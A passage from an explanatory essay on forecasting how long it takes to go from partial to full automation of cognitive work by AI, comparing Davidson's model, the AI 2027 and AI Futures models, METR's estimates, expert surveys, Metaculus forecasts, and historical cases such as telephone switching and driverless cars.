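| 3 times a year | 3.4 years | 2.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 10 times a year | 2.4 years | 1.6 years | 1.2 years |

Feedback shortens the interval less here than in Davidson's simulation, where it cut the interval by more than half. In this calculation, AI speeds up only software, and growth in training compute already covers a large part of the gap. For a gap of 6 OOMs, the intervals with feedback range from 1.8 to 3.8 years.

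The calculation leaves out the possible slowdown in compute and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, so the true interval could be longer. It also assumes that automating the last tasks takes almost no time, because software progress becomes extremely fast as the automated share approaches 100 percent. A training run lasting several months would make this slower, however good the software was.

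METR's estimate, on the other hand, implies a faster start than the calculation does. In the table, software progress at 20 percent automation is at most 1.25 times its normal speed, but a 1.7-fold speed-up in AI progress requires software to improve at least twice as fast as normal. Some of the difference could be because AI has automated more of AI research than of the rest of the economy, as Davidson expected. Anthropic may also be ahead of other developers, or its models may have improved more on benchmarks than on other work.

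The early part of the gap affects the result most. With threefold software progress and feedback proportional to research, about 1.3 of the 1.9 years pass before AI reaches 60 percent automation. If the speed-up at Anthropic applies to ordinary work and to other companies, it would shorten the slowest part of the gap.

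## Intervals between milestones in AI research

The best data on AI speeding up its own development come from AI companies and concern programming and research. A forecaster can use these data more directly by starting the interval at a milestone in AI research instead of at the automation of 20 percent of the economy. The AI Futures Project starts its interval at the Automated Coder and ends it at top-expert-dominating AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An intermediate milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

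The Automated Coder milestone almost certainly comes later than Davidson's 20 percent milestone for AI research, because a company that could do without its programmers has automated far more than 20 percent of their work. An interval that starts at the Automated Coder should therefore be shorter than Davidson's, and a forecaster can't add one group's interval to the other's milestone.

### Adding gaps to the date of a benchmark

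The approach became widely known through *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI goes from full automation of coding to superintelligence within a year. The authors considered 2027 the most likely year for this, though their median dates were somewhat later. They used intervals twice in the supporting research, once to forecast when coding would be automated and once to forecast when superintelligence would follow.

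Their first milestone was the "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at the leading company does, much faster and more cheaply. One way they estimated when it would arrive was by extending METR's trend in time horizons. A time horizon is the length of the tasks that AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the tasks take people.

The other method, "benchmarks and gaps", starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of problems in machine-learning engineering. The forecasters estimated when AI would saturate the benchmark, meaning that it would score about as high as the test can usefully measure. An AI at that level could still be a poor replacement for an engineer, because benchmark problems are fairly short and come with a score to aim for. The forecasters listed what would still be missing, such as handling much longer tasks, large bodies of code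 and work without ready-made feedback, and estimated how long each would take:

date of superhuman coder = date of benchmark saturation + gap 1 + gap 2 + ...

This is the basic sum for an automation interval, with the interval split into named gaps. The split makes it easier to see where forecasters disagree. But developers work on several of these problems at once, so to avoid counting the same months twice, the estimate for each gap must include only the time left after the earlier gaps have closed.

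The list of gaps can also be incomplete. *comments on ai 2027*, a discussion of the scenario, includes the objection that there is no particular reason to accept this set of gaps, which omits the ability to come up with new ideas or paradigms. A reply argues that superhuman coding doesn't require much of that ability. That is reasonable for coding, but a Superhuman AI Researcher clearly does need new ideas, so the estimate for the next interval has to account for them.

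### titotal's criticism and the authors' reply

The most detailed criticism came from the pseudonymous blogger titotal, who examined the equations and code in June 2025. One of his main criticisms was of the "superexponential" curve for time horizons, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. The curve affected both methods, because one of the gaps was the time AI needed to learn longer tasks.

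If the first doubling of the time horizon takes 5 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 50 months, after which the time horizon is infinite. Starting from a much shorter time horizon delays this date only a little. The forecast therefore depends largely on the choice of curve, and much less than it seems to on data about current AI.

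The paper defended the shape on the grounds that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, which a finite time horizon can't represent. It conceded that the argument is stronger for very long tasks. Going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks probably requires few new skills, but it is much less clear that going from one-day to ten-day tasks is easier than the doublings before it.

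titotal also criticised how the model estimated the help AI would give to research before it could code at a superhuman level. The authors at first said the resulting speed-up seemed reasonable. When they rebuilt the model, they found that they had not properly allowed for ideas getting harder to find, and that a bug had inflated the speed-up from intermediate AI. Correcting the treatment of this early automation delayed the superhuman coder by about two years. With other changes, the new model put it three to five years later than the old one. In AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the group acknowledged that some of his points had been useful in developing the replacement.

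The criticism was therefore right on an important point, although the group has since moved its dates earlier again because of faster progress in 2026. This doesn't show that the old equations were right, because an inflated speed-up and an underestimate of how fast AI would improve can cancel out.

### Dividing human time by AI's speed

To forecast the time from the superhuman coder to superintelligence, *AI 2027* first estimated how long each step would take if the existing human staff did all the software research. It then estimated how much faster AI would make that research (the "progress multiplier") at the start and end of each step. A simulation raised the multiplier gradually from one value to the other and added up the time.

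Suppose human researchers would need five years to get from the superhuman coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher, and the multiplier rises from 5 to 25 along the way. If it grows by the same percentage with each unit of progress, it averages about 10, so the step takes about six months. If human researchers would need ten years, the step takes about a year.

No one has observed the human-only time for such a step, since the researchers who take it will have AI to help them. The multiplier is almost as hard to check in advance. The interval is the human-only time divided by the multiplier, and both are guesses, so an error in either carries over in full. For example, halving the multiplier throughout doubles the interval. The calculation also assumed no growth in computing power during the takeoff, which made the estimated takeoff too slow.

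Forecasters can also revise the interval in *AI 2027* by measuring how fast events are following the scenario, without estimating these quantities again. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions with events and found that progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that pace, the takeoff would last about a year and a half instead of one year, running from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the figure to about 75 percent, which would make the takeoff about 16 months long and end it in late 2028.

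This method stretches the interval in the same proportion as the time before it. That is reasonable if the scenario is wrong only about the speed of progress. It would fail if, for example, benchmark scores kept rising on schedule but research needed much more computing power than in the scenario. Before counting any help from AI, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in training compute and staff to delay progress further.

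### The AI Futures Model and research taste

The AI Futures Project released the replacement, the AI Futures Model, in December 2025. It has three stages, which all use the same equations. In the first, AI gradually automates coding until it reaches the Automated Coder level. In the second, it improves at choosing and interpreting experiments until it becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher. In the third, it does all the research itself and then surpasses top experts in other work.

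The group calls the skill that matters most after coding "research taste". It covers setting a direction, choosing experiments and learning from the results. Computing power limits how many experiments a company can run, so even faster coding soon stops helping much, while better taste lets the company learn more from each experiment.

The model measures research taste by the value researchers get from an experiment. Lifland's median estimate, as of August 2026, is that a top researcher gets 4 times as much value from an experiment as a median one. AI's taste is measured on the same scale, in standard deviations of human ability. Lifland's median estimate is that it rises by 2.3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, and Kokotajlo's is 3.

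A rough calculation shows how much this rate affects the second stage. If AI has the taste of a median researcher and the best human is three standard deviations higher, AI progress at the 2025 pace would close the gap in one year using Kokotajlo's rate, or in about 16 months using Lifland's. If progress were 1.7 times as fast, these times would fall to about seven and nine months.

Progress after that depends on whether better taste speeds up the search for improvements more than the growing difficulty of finding them slows it down. The group tested this by letting taste improve while holding coding and computing power fixed. With Lifland's inputs in the December version, each doubling of research speed took 20 percent longer than the last in the median case, so progress would slow down without more computing power or other help. In 38 percent of simulations, however, each doubling took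 less time than the last. In 17 percent, the doublings accelerated at least as strongly as in the older *AI 2027* forecast.

### How this differs from Davidson's scheme

Like Davidson's model, the AI Futures Model uses effective compute, but it measures automation as a percentage of tasks mainly for coding. It treats research taste as a skill that AI can have to varying degrees. An AI with excellent taste can therefore speed up research even when people and AI could already do every research task.

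This avoids guessing how much harder the last tasks in the economy are to automate than the first fifth. The model instead needs an estimate of how quickly research taste improves. The group originally based this estimate on how fast AI had passed through the human range in other skills. That evidence is more relevant than a comparison of animal brains, but choosing a research direction may have little in common with the skills that were easy to measure.

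The two models also set the level of compute in different ways. Davidson starts from an estimate based on the human brain and works down to the 20 percent milestone, while the AI Futures Project extends a trend from current AI until it reaches the Automated Coder. The original version of the AI Futures Project's model used the trend in METR's time horizon, but no one knows how long a task AI must be able to complete to replace a whole coding staff. Changing one parameter for the shape of the trend could also move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

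Davidson's simulation also lets AI improve chips and attract investment, while the AI Futures Model takes the growth of computing power as given. This could matter if the interval lasted several years. Halstead, one of the forecasters, thinks that including hardware research would make takeoffs of five years or more quite unlikely, so he limits the length of many of his simulated takeoffs. He also sets a six-month minimum for a quarter of them, in case research has delays that the model lacks. In 2026, the AI Futures Project added one such delay, the time a company needs to train a new AI model before it can benefit from better algorithms, which slowed the takeoff somewhat.

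The end point is probably the weakest part of the estimate. The group describes its conversion from research ability to general ability as very rough. Its working definition of top-expert-dominating AI requires an AI that could fully automate 95 percent of remote jobs, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. Davidson allows a year and includes the thinking involved in manual work, so the two end points are similar but not the same.

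### About a year and a half from coding to everything

The AI Futures Project estimates that the interval from Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI would be about 1.5 years if companies go as fast as they technically can. Its forecasts have assumed this pace since August 2026, so a regulation or an agreement to slow down would lengthen the interval.

The range around this figure is wide. In December 2025, Lifland's version of the model gave a 26 percent chance of going from Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year, and a 43 percent chance of doing so in under three years. He raised these to 30 and 60 percent in his own forecast, mainly because the model left out the automation of hardware and of the wider economy. Superintelligence is a higher bar than top-expert-dominating AI, so the chances of reaching the latter within the same periods would be somewhat higher.

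The early revisions somewhat support adding an interval of fixed length. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved about a year and a half earlier, and Lifland's had moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project reported that the group's medians for top-expert-dominating AI moved by about the same amount, so the interval between the two milestones changed little. The new evidence came mostly from longer time horizons and more useful coding agents, so it provided little information about research taste.

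### METR's simpler model

Kwa's small model, which METR published in February 2026, simplifies the AI Futures Model and makes deliberately conservative assumptions. In the model's median case, AI does more than 99 percent of AI research and development by late 2032, assuming compute and algorithms keep improving at their current rates.

Kwa suspects that current trends would lead to extremely powerful AI even without full coding automation or superhuman research taste. In most of the simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035, and AI efficiency is at least 1,000 times higher. Someone who rejects the AI Futures Project's account of research taste can therefore still expect very fast progress, but several years later.

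The small number of parameters in Kwa's model may make its result look more certain than it is. One of the AI Futures Project's forecasters thought the model gave an implausibly high probability of 99 percent automation of AI research before 2040. The model also gives a date for the end of research automation but no separate interval from an Automated Coder, so it is mainly useful here as a check on the final date. A forecaster who expects an Automated Coder in 2028 and adds 1.5 years would expect top-expert-dominating AI about three years before Kwa's model predicts that AI will do nearly all AI research.

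### From 2 times to 20 times

By August 2026, the AI Futures Project preferred to forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive by extrapolating the uplift that AI gives software engineers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives a version that needs only three numbers. It extrapolates uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1 means that AI provides no help.

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder, and 5 months for uplift minus 1 to double. It has to grow from 1 to 19:

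log2(19) = 4.25 doublings

4.25 × 5 months = 21 months

Counting from August 2026, this gives May 2028. The same sum with other inputs gives quite different dates:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Time needed | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 5 months | 2.7 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 2 times | 3.6 months | 4.25 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 2 times | 5 months | 4.25 | 21 months | May 2028 |
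| 1.2 times | 5 months | 6.6 | 33 months | May 2029 |

The faster doubling time comes from surveys of Anthropic's employees. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold, which would mean a doubling time of two months. But the second survey asked about Claude Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's usual trend. Correcting for this lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used 5 months because other researchers he respects thought the growth was slower.

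The surveys also had different respondents and summarized their answers differently. The first result was the median for employees chosen from the 30 heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the second was a geometric mean. If employees always exaggerate the part AI adds by the same factor, this doesn't affect the doubling time but does make the starting uplift too high.

The low starting figure of 1.2 is the top of the 1.04 to 1.2 range from METR's trial with software developers. As METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains, the true effect was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part or left out tasks they expected AI to speed up. Many also ran several agents at once, which makes the time spent on each task a poor measure. An uplift of 1.2 was therefore probably too low for AI companies by August, although 4 may well have been too high.

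The uplift required for an Automated Coder matters less than the starting uplift. Raising the requirement from 20 to 32, the full model's value, adds less than four months to the basic estimate. Starting at 1.2 instead of 2 adds a year, because the quantity that has to double, uplift minus 1, then starts at 0.2 instead of 1.

A reader of the August update raised the more basic objection that engineers who work 20 times as fast with AI may still be essential. If AI automated 95 percent of the tasks and couldn't do the rest at all, uplift would be at least 20, but a company would still get nothing done without its programmers. The full model handles this by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task, and by estimating when AI alone will be as useful as people alone. The simple sum can't represent a few tasks that AI remains unable to do.

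The group also used time horizons and the revenue of leading AI companies to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because all three methods gave him nearly the same answer. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one person chose the main inputs to all three methods and they all depend on the same projection of AI progress.

His final median in August was November 2027, compared with January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. The earliest and latest of these medians for the start of the interval are more than two years apart, which is longer than the interval's estimated length.

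### The November revision

Three months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic led to a much larger change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from it that AI was speeding up AI progress to 1.7 times the historical rate. Even Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. The speed-up came about five months earlier than in *AI 2027*, although in August overall progress had seemed slower than in that scenario.

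All the forecasters in the group now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if no one deliberately slows development. Kokotajlo previously gave a 50 percent chance of one before 2029. The forecasters put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent.

They used several simple extrapolations as well as the full model:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
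| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's automation index | Late 2027 |
| Software research uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

Most of the simple methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, so their dates could be too late even if the trends are right. The methods also aren't independent, because several use Anthropic's data and more than one uses self-reported uplift.

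The extrapolation of Anthropic's automation index shows that a forecast can depend heavily on what a level means. Claude led 1 percent of the work in March and 26 percent in August, and an S-shaped curve through those shares passes 90 percent in January 2027. But people still supervise that work, whereas a Superhuman AI Researcher must work without supervision. The "autonomous" level was still empty in August, so it had no trend to extend. A date of late 2027 requires AI to pass through the last level about as readily as the earlier ones.

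Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the revision but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 slightly below 50 percent. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks much of the evidence had been available for months and people were responding to it late.

### What filtering does to the interval

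The group got the February 2027 date by running the existing model with its usual range of inputs, discarding the runs that didn't match the observed speed-up, and calculating new medians from the rest. As in Davidson's simulations, the interval changes along with the date. A run is more likely to show a large speed-up in 2026 if its inputs make AI very useful to research, and those inputs remain in place for the rest of the run.

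Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes the same link without a simulation. Evidence that AI is more useful than expected suggests both that less progress remains before later milestones and that AI will make this progress faster.

In the December version of the model, 17 percent of all simulations had doublings of research speed that accelerated at least as strongly as in *AI 2027*, compared with 35 percent of those that reached a superhuman coder in 2027. Kokotajlo wasn't sure the link between early arrival and faster acceleration was that strong. If AI takes longer to arrive, companies will have accumulated far more computing power, and the remaining steps could go very quickly.

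In the filtered runs of the November model, the median date for AI to match a median researcher's taste is September 2026, and a Superhuman AI Researcher follows five months later. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) reports that the group's model has a median of July 2027 for top-expert-dominating AI, which leaves only another five months for the final step. The 1.5-year interval from the Automated Coder can't simply be added to the new dates, because it came from runs in which AI was speeding up research much less.

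Adding observations can also push the forecast later. The dates moved later when runs also had to show a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, because this requirement excluded many runs that had risen more steeply to reach 1.7 in November and would have kept rising steeply.

Filtering has a serious weakness when the observation is this unexpected. If fewer than 4 percent of the runs in the most aggressive version reach 1.7, a set of 10,000 leaves fewer than 400, most with extreme inputs. The filter also treats 1.7 as a reliable measurement, despite METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall acceleration at Anthropic. Weighting each run by how well it fits that whole range would be better. Runs with a smaller speed-up would then count too, and because they are far more common, the result would probably fall between the August forecast and February 2027.

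Some of the speed-up may also have come from extra computing power rather than from AI. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that Anthropic has probably been giving its researchers more computing power for experiments, since experiments become more valuable when AI makes researchers more productive. If this computing power had grown at twice its usual rate, it could by itself have made progress 1.24 times as fast. Filtering for a speed-up of 1.7 from AI would then select inputs that exaggerate how much AI helps, making the estimated interval too short.

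He also doubts that AI makes Anthropic's researchers many times faster. By his calculation, a sevenfold uplift would mean that the company would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than its best AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about such trade-offs, the median answer was that they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount to keep frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. He estimates that this corresponds to an uplift of about 1.3. That figure understates AI's total effect because it excludes the help GPT-5.2 already gave, but it is still far below 7. Researchers are also less likely to answer carelessly when asked what they would give up than when asked how many times faster AI makes them.

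### Why the model missed

Lifland and colleagues considered both wrong inputs and flaws in the model's structure, but they called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. One of their leading candidates concerns AI whose coding ability is already close to the Automated Coder level.

The length of the remaining interval depends on which explanation is right. If AI has automated coding sooner than expected but its research taste is unchanged, the first stage is nearly over and the second is as long as before. If taste has also improved sooner, the second stage is partly over too. Coding help may also speed up research more than in the model, perhaps because computing power for experiments is less of a bottleneck. That would shorten every later stage. Filtering on the speed-up alone can't separate these cases, because any of them could produce a figure of 1.7.

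### From AI research to other expert work

Even a perfect measurement of the speed-up at Anthropic would leave the last stage uncertain. Tadepalli points out that people who expect a long wait for superintelligence often accept that AI will automate AI research, but doubt that such an AI would soon match experts in all other fields, because it would have to collect data from them. METR's assessment contains no evidence on this, so a forecaster who held that view before November has little reason to abandon it now.

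ronbodkin built a variant of the November model that shows how much the last stage could matter. He divides research taste into two skills. One is judging whether a result from a small experiment will hold up in a large one, which AI can practise because the large experiment provides an answer. The other is judging whether a better score reflects real value, for which feedback is slow and hard to measure. He lets the first improve by 3 standard deviations a year at the 2025 pace, as in the AI Futures Model, and the second by only 0.5.

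With these rates, top-expert-dominating AI arrives in February 2029. When he sets both rates to 3, it arrives in June 2027, close to the group's median. One assumption about a hard-to-test skill therefore adds 20 months, more than the 1.5-year interval from the Automated Coder.

The rate of 0.5 standard deviations a year is ronbodkin's guess. But the evidence for a faster rate comes largely from work that is easy to score. The AI Futures Project raised some of its estimates after early results from P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste on tasks with verifiable answers. AI could do equally well on such tasks whether the slower skill improves by 0.5 standard deviations a year or by 3.

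## Checking an interval against surveys and past automation

A forecaster can also compare simulated intervals with what AI researchers and experienced forecasters expect, and with how long machines took to take over earlier kinds of work. Both comparisons are harder than they look, because survey answers depend on the question's wording, and historical records often show when people bought a machine rather than when it became good enough to do the work.

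### A survey with a 69-year gap

In the autumn of 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran the largest survey of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports answers from 2,778 people who had recently published in at least one of six leading AI venues, about 15 percent of those contacted.

One question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another was when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. For both, respondents were supposed to consider only feasibility, not adoption.

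| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

Both questions describe an end point, so the 69 years between their medians is not an automation interval. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, or come very close, because occupations are made up of tasks. The true interval between the two should therefore be almost zero. Grace and colleagues found the gap surprising and don't know what causes it.

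The questions differed in ways that could have affected the answers. Before estimating when every occupation would be automated, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job they expected to be among the last automated, so they had a hard case in mind. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have thought of physical work, or actual adoption, when they read "occupations".

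Respondents most often named computer and mathematical jobs as hard cases. This is their own field, and AI has since automated an unusually large share of its work. People probably see the difficult parts of their own job more clearly than those of other jobs.

A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Researchers asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50 percent expected machines to do every task in 17 years, while those asked for the chance in particular years expected it in 34. That 17-year difference is almost six times Davidson's median interval. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) cites framing effects in this survey as one reason not to rely on expert opinion for dates.

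The gap between tasks and occupations also varies between surveys. It was 104 years in the 2022 survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the 2016 survey, in which 352 researchers put the automation of all labour 122 years away, about 77 years after machines could do every task. Using the 10 percent dates from the 2023 survey instead of the medians would give an interval of ten years.

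Even with perfect wording, subtracting medians can give an interval that hardly anyone believes in. Suppose three people date partial and full automation as follows:

| | Partial | Full | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 2030 | 2050 | 20 years |
| Second person | 2035 | 2036 | 1 year |
| Third person | 2040 | 2041 | 1 year |

The median dates are 2035 and 2041, six years apart, but the median interval is one year. Asking each person for the interval is better than subtracting the median dates.

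Grace and colleagues asked directly about one interval, but it starts at full automation instead of ending there. Asked to suppose that machines could already do every task, the median respondent gave a 20 percent chance that technological progress would become dramatically faster within two years, and an 80 percent chance within thirty. These medians hadn't changed since 2016. They fit poorly with Davidson's simulations, in which software progress is already extremely fast a year before full automation. However, the question covers all technology, and better AI software wouldn't immediately speed up drug trials or power station construction.

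### Forecasts of the interval itself

Since December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus, an online platform that combines many people's predictions, have been estimating how many months will pass between the first "weak" artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the first superintelligent AI. In 2026 the median was 28.1 months, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 8 months to almost 10 years.

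Under the rules, the interval starts and ends at different points from Davidson's. Weak AGI is a single system that passes a short list of tests, including a Turing test, a school mathematics exam and a video game. Superintelligent AI has to match or beat the best humans at anything people could do in 2021, including physical tasks. The interval therefore starts at a set of tests that doesn't correspond to any particular share of the world's work, and ends later than full automation of cognitive tasks.

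The forecast has changed in an interesting way:

| | November 2024 | October 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median date of weak AGI | 2 October 2027 | 27 September 2027 | 3 September 2027 |
| Median time from weak AGI to superintelligence | 42.2 months | 32.6 months | 28.1 months |

The expected start moved by only a month, but the interval became a third shorter. Adding the 2024 interval to the 2026 start date would give an end date 14 months later than the platform's forecasters predict. Some of the change may come from new forecasters, since the number of people answering the interval question rose from 283 to 357.

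The platform's forecasts are also inconsistent. Adding 28.1 months to September 2027 gives superintelligence in January 2030, but the median date for the first "general" AI, which has to do well on academic and coding tests and handle a robotics task, is November 2030. The harder milestone would then come ten months before the easier one, which makes little sense. About 1,900 people answered the question about general AI, roughly five times as many as gave an interval, so the two medians come largely from different people. A forecaster who uses either number should check it against the other.

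### What panels expect once AI can do research

A pilot study came closer to covering the feedback that shortens Davidson's interval. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports forecasts from eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting and ten "superforecasters", who have some of the best records in forecasting tournaments. METR ran the study with the Forecasting Research Institute, which specialises in such surveys.

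The main question was whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024, a threefold acceleration. The median probability was 20 percent among experts and 8 percent among superforecasters.

The superforecasters and experts also gave forecasts that assumed AI had reached certain abilities. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18 percent, while the experts' barely changed, to 20.5 percent. If a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not, though some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

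At three times the recent growth rate, a gap of four orders of magnitude would take about 16 months to cross instead of four years. The participants therefore thought such a short interval was possible but unlikely before 2029. A low answer could mean either that automating research won't help much or only that it will happen too late to count. With 18 participants, some of whom disagreed by several orders of magnitude on certain questions, the medians could easily have been different. The 1.9-fold speed-up that METR later estimated at Anthropic is nearly halfway from the normal rate to triple, but the threshold requires the faster pace to last for two years.

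A larger panel, surveyed in April and May 2026 for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), expects a much longer wait. The survey defines AGI as AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals on at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This is close to full automation of cognitive work. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100 and, if so, expected this in 2050.

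The same experts expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent reliability by 2030, 20 years before their later date of 2050. The superforecasters' dates of 2028 and 2047 are 19 years apart. These intervals again come from the mistake of subtracting medians, and the later dates also include any time the panel takes to agree. Still, correcting for these problems would probably not reduce 20 years to three. Most of the panel seems to expect either a very wide gap between the milestones or little help from AI in crossing it.

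The panel's record on near-term forecasts is a reason to discount this. In late 2025, its median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent shortly after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. That test was small, but the forecast for software tasks fared similarly. The experts expected AI to manage tasks of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and a model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

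The right correction to the interval depends on why the experts were wrong. If AI progresses twice as fast as they think throughout, their 20 years become 10. If they underestimate only progress on tests, the early milestone comes sooner but the date of full automation doesn't change, so the interval gets longer.

Averages also obscure disagreement among experts. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers, who largely agreed that AI would progress from assistant to autonomous developer of AI. They disagreed about what would happen next, with academics more doubtful of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Experts at a July 2025 workshop were similarly divided. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, describes some observers who see AI's growing part in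 research as the start of full automation and others who see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

Company researchers have seen more of the relevant evidence, but they also have more reason to believe that their work will change the world. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes from preliminary evidence that automating AI R&D could compress years of progress into months, but acknowledges that much remains uncertain. A median of 20 years from a panel divided like this could easily fall between one group that expects two years and another that expects fifty.

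### Ninety years of telephone switching

Past automation provides examples of completed intervals. Telephone operators used to connect each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented a machine to do this in 1889, and the first automatic exchange opened in La Porte, Indiana, in 1892, according to the Richmond Fed. AT&T, which dominated American telephone service, installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and closed its last manual exchange in 1978.

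*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) attributes part of the early delay in automating telephone switching to the machines' limited capability. AT&T's trials in the early 1900s failed, and its machines needed more than another decade to match operators for speed and accuracy. By 1917, 28 years after the invention in 1889, they could do the main part of the operators' job well enough for AT&T to recommend them for local calls in large cities.

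Adoption took another six decades. Dial service reached 32 percent of AT&T's system by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940. The first 60 percent took 21 years, and the last 40 percent took 38.

Automating the last telephone exchanges depended more on cheaper machines than on more capable ones. The number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of subscribers, so 100 subscribers can make about 5,000 connections and 10,000 can make about 50 million. Operators struggled in cities but coped well in villages, where a machine saved little. By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in the study had at least partly switched to machines, compared with 7 percent of those outside the largest 500. AT&T's last manual exchange served an island of about 2,000 people. A family company in Bryant Pond, Maine, kept a hand-cranked switchboard in the owners' living room until October 1983, according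 to *Tom Farley's Landline Telephone History*.

Part of the long tail belongs in an interval like Davidson's, because not all of it was slow adoption. "Readily" in Davidson's definition includes being profitable, so many small exchanges wouldn't have counted as automatable in 1940, even though the machines worked well in the nearest city. Profitability at small sites should be less of a problem for AI, because a small office can use the same model as a large one without buying its own equipment, but each office still has to reorganise its work.

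AT&T's engineers expected machines to reduce the need for telephone operators by 70 to 80 percent. When a smaller city switched to dial, the number of operators fell by only about half, because people still handled long-distance, information and emergency calls. Machines took over the simplest and most frequent task first, and operators kept the less regular ones for longer.

AT&T's monopoly doesn't explain the delay very well. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, and the same transition in Australia lasted from 1912 to 1991, both under state-owned services. But we can't learn from any of these countries how feedback affects an interval, since automatic exchanges didn't help engineers design better exchanges.

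### Eleven years to remove the driver

Google began its self-driving car project in 2009. The project became Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in October 2020 in about 50 square miles of suburbs near Phoenix, according to The Robot Report's *Waymo Launches World's First Robotaxi Service Without Safety Drivers*. Earlier that year, only 5 to 10 percent of Waymo's rides had been fully driverless, and those were for a small group who had signed confidentiality agreements (Waymo, 2020). An employee still monitored the car on public rides.

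Waymo removed drivers from its cars slowly. Its chief executive, John Krafcik, told BNN Bloomberg (2020) that it took two years to get three cars running at once without a driver, and another year to get a hundred.

Driving shows why the last part of automating a task can take so much of the time. If a car can handle 99 of every 100 trips, but nobody can tell in advance which trip will go wrong, every trip still needs a driver and the automation saves almost no labour. The same is true of office work where mistakes are expensive and hard to notice, such as checking whether a contract exposes a company to a lawsuit. The problem is much smaller for writing code that a computer can test. A forecaster who expects a lot of the remaining cognitive work to resemble driving should allow more time for the end of the interval, even if AI's average performance is improving quickly.

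After 2020, capability is difficult to separate from adoption. Waymo started public driverless service in San Francisco in 2022 and carried its first driverless passengers in Los Angeles in 2023. Each new city required more cars, but it also brought unfamiliar roads and traffic, so some of the delay still came from the software's limits. Driverless cars collected data that could improve later versions, but people still did the research, so this feedback is much weaker than the feedback from AI that designs and runs its own experiments.

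### From beginner to champion at chess and Go

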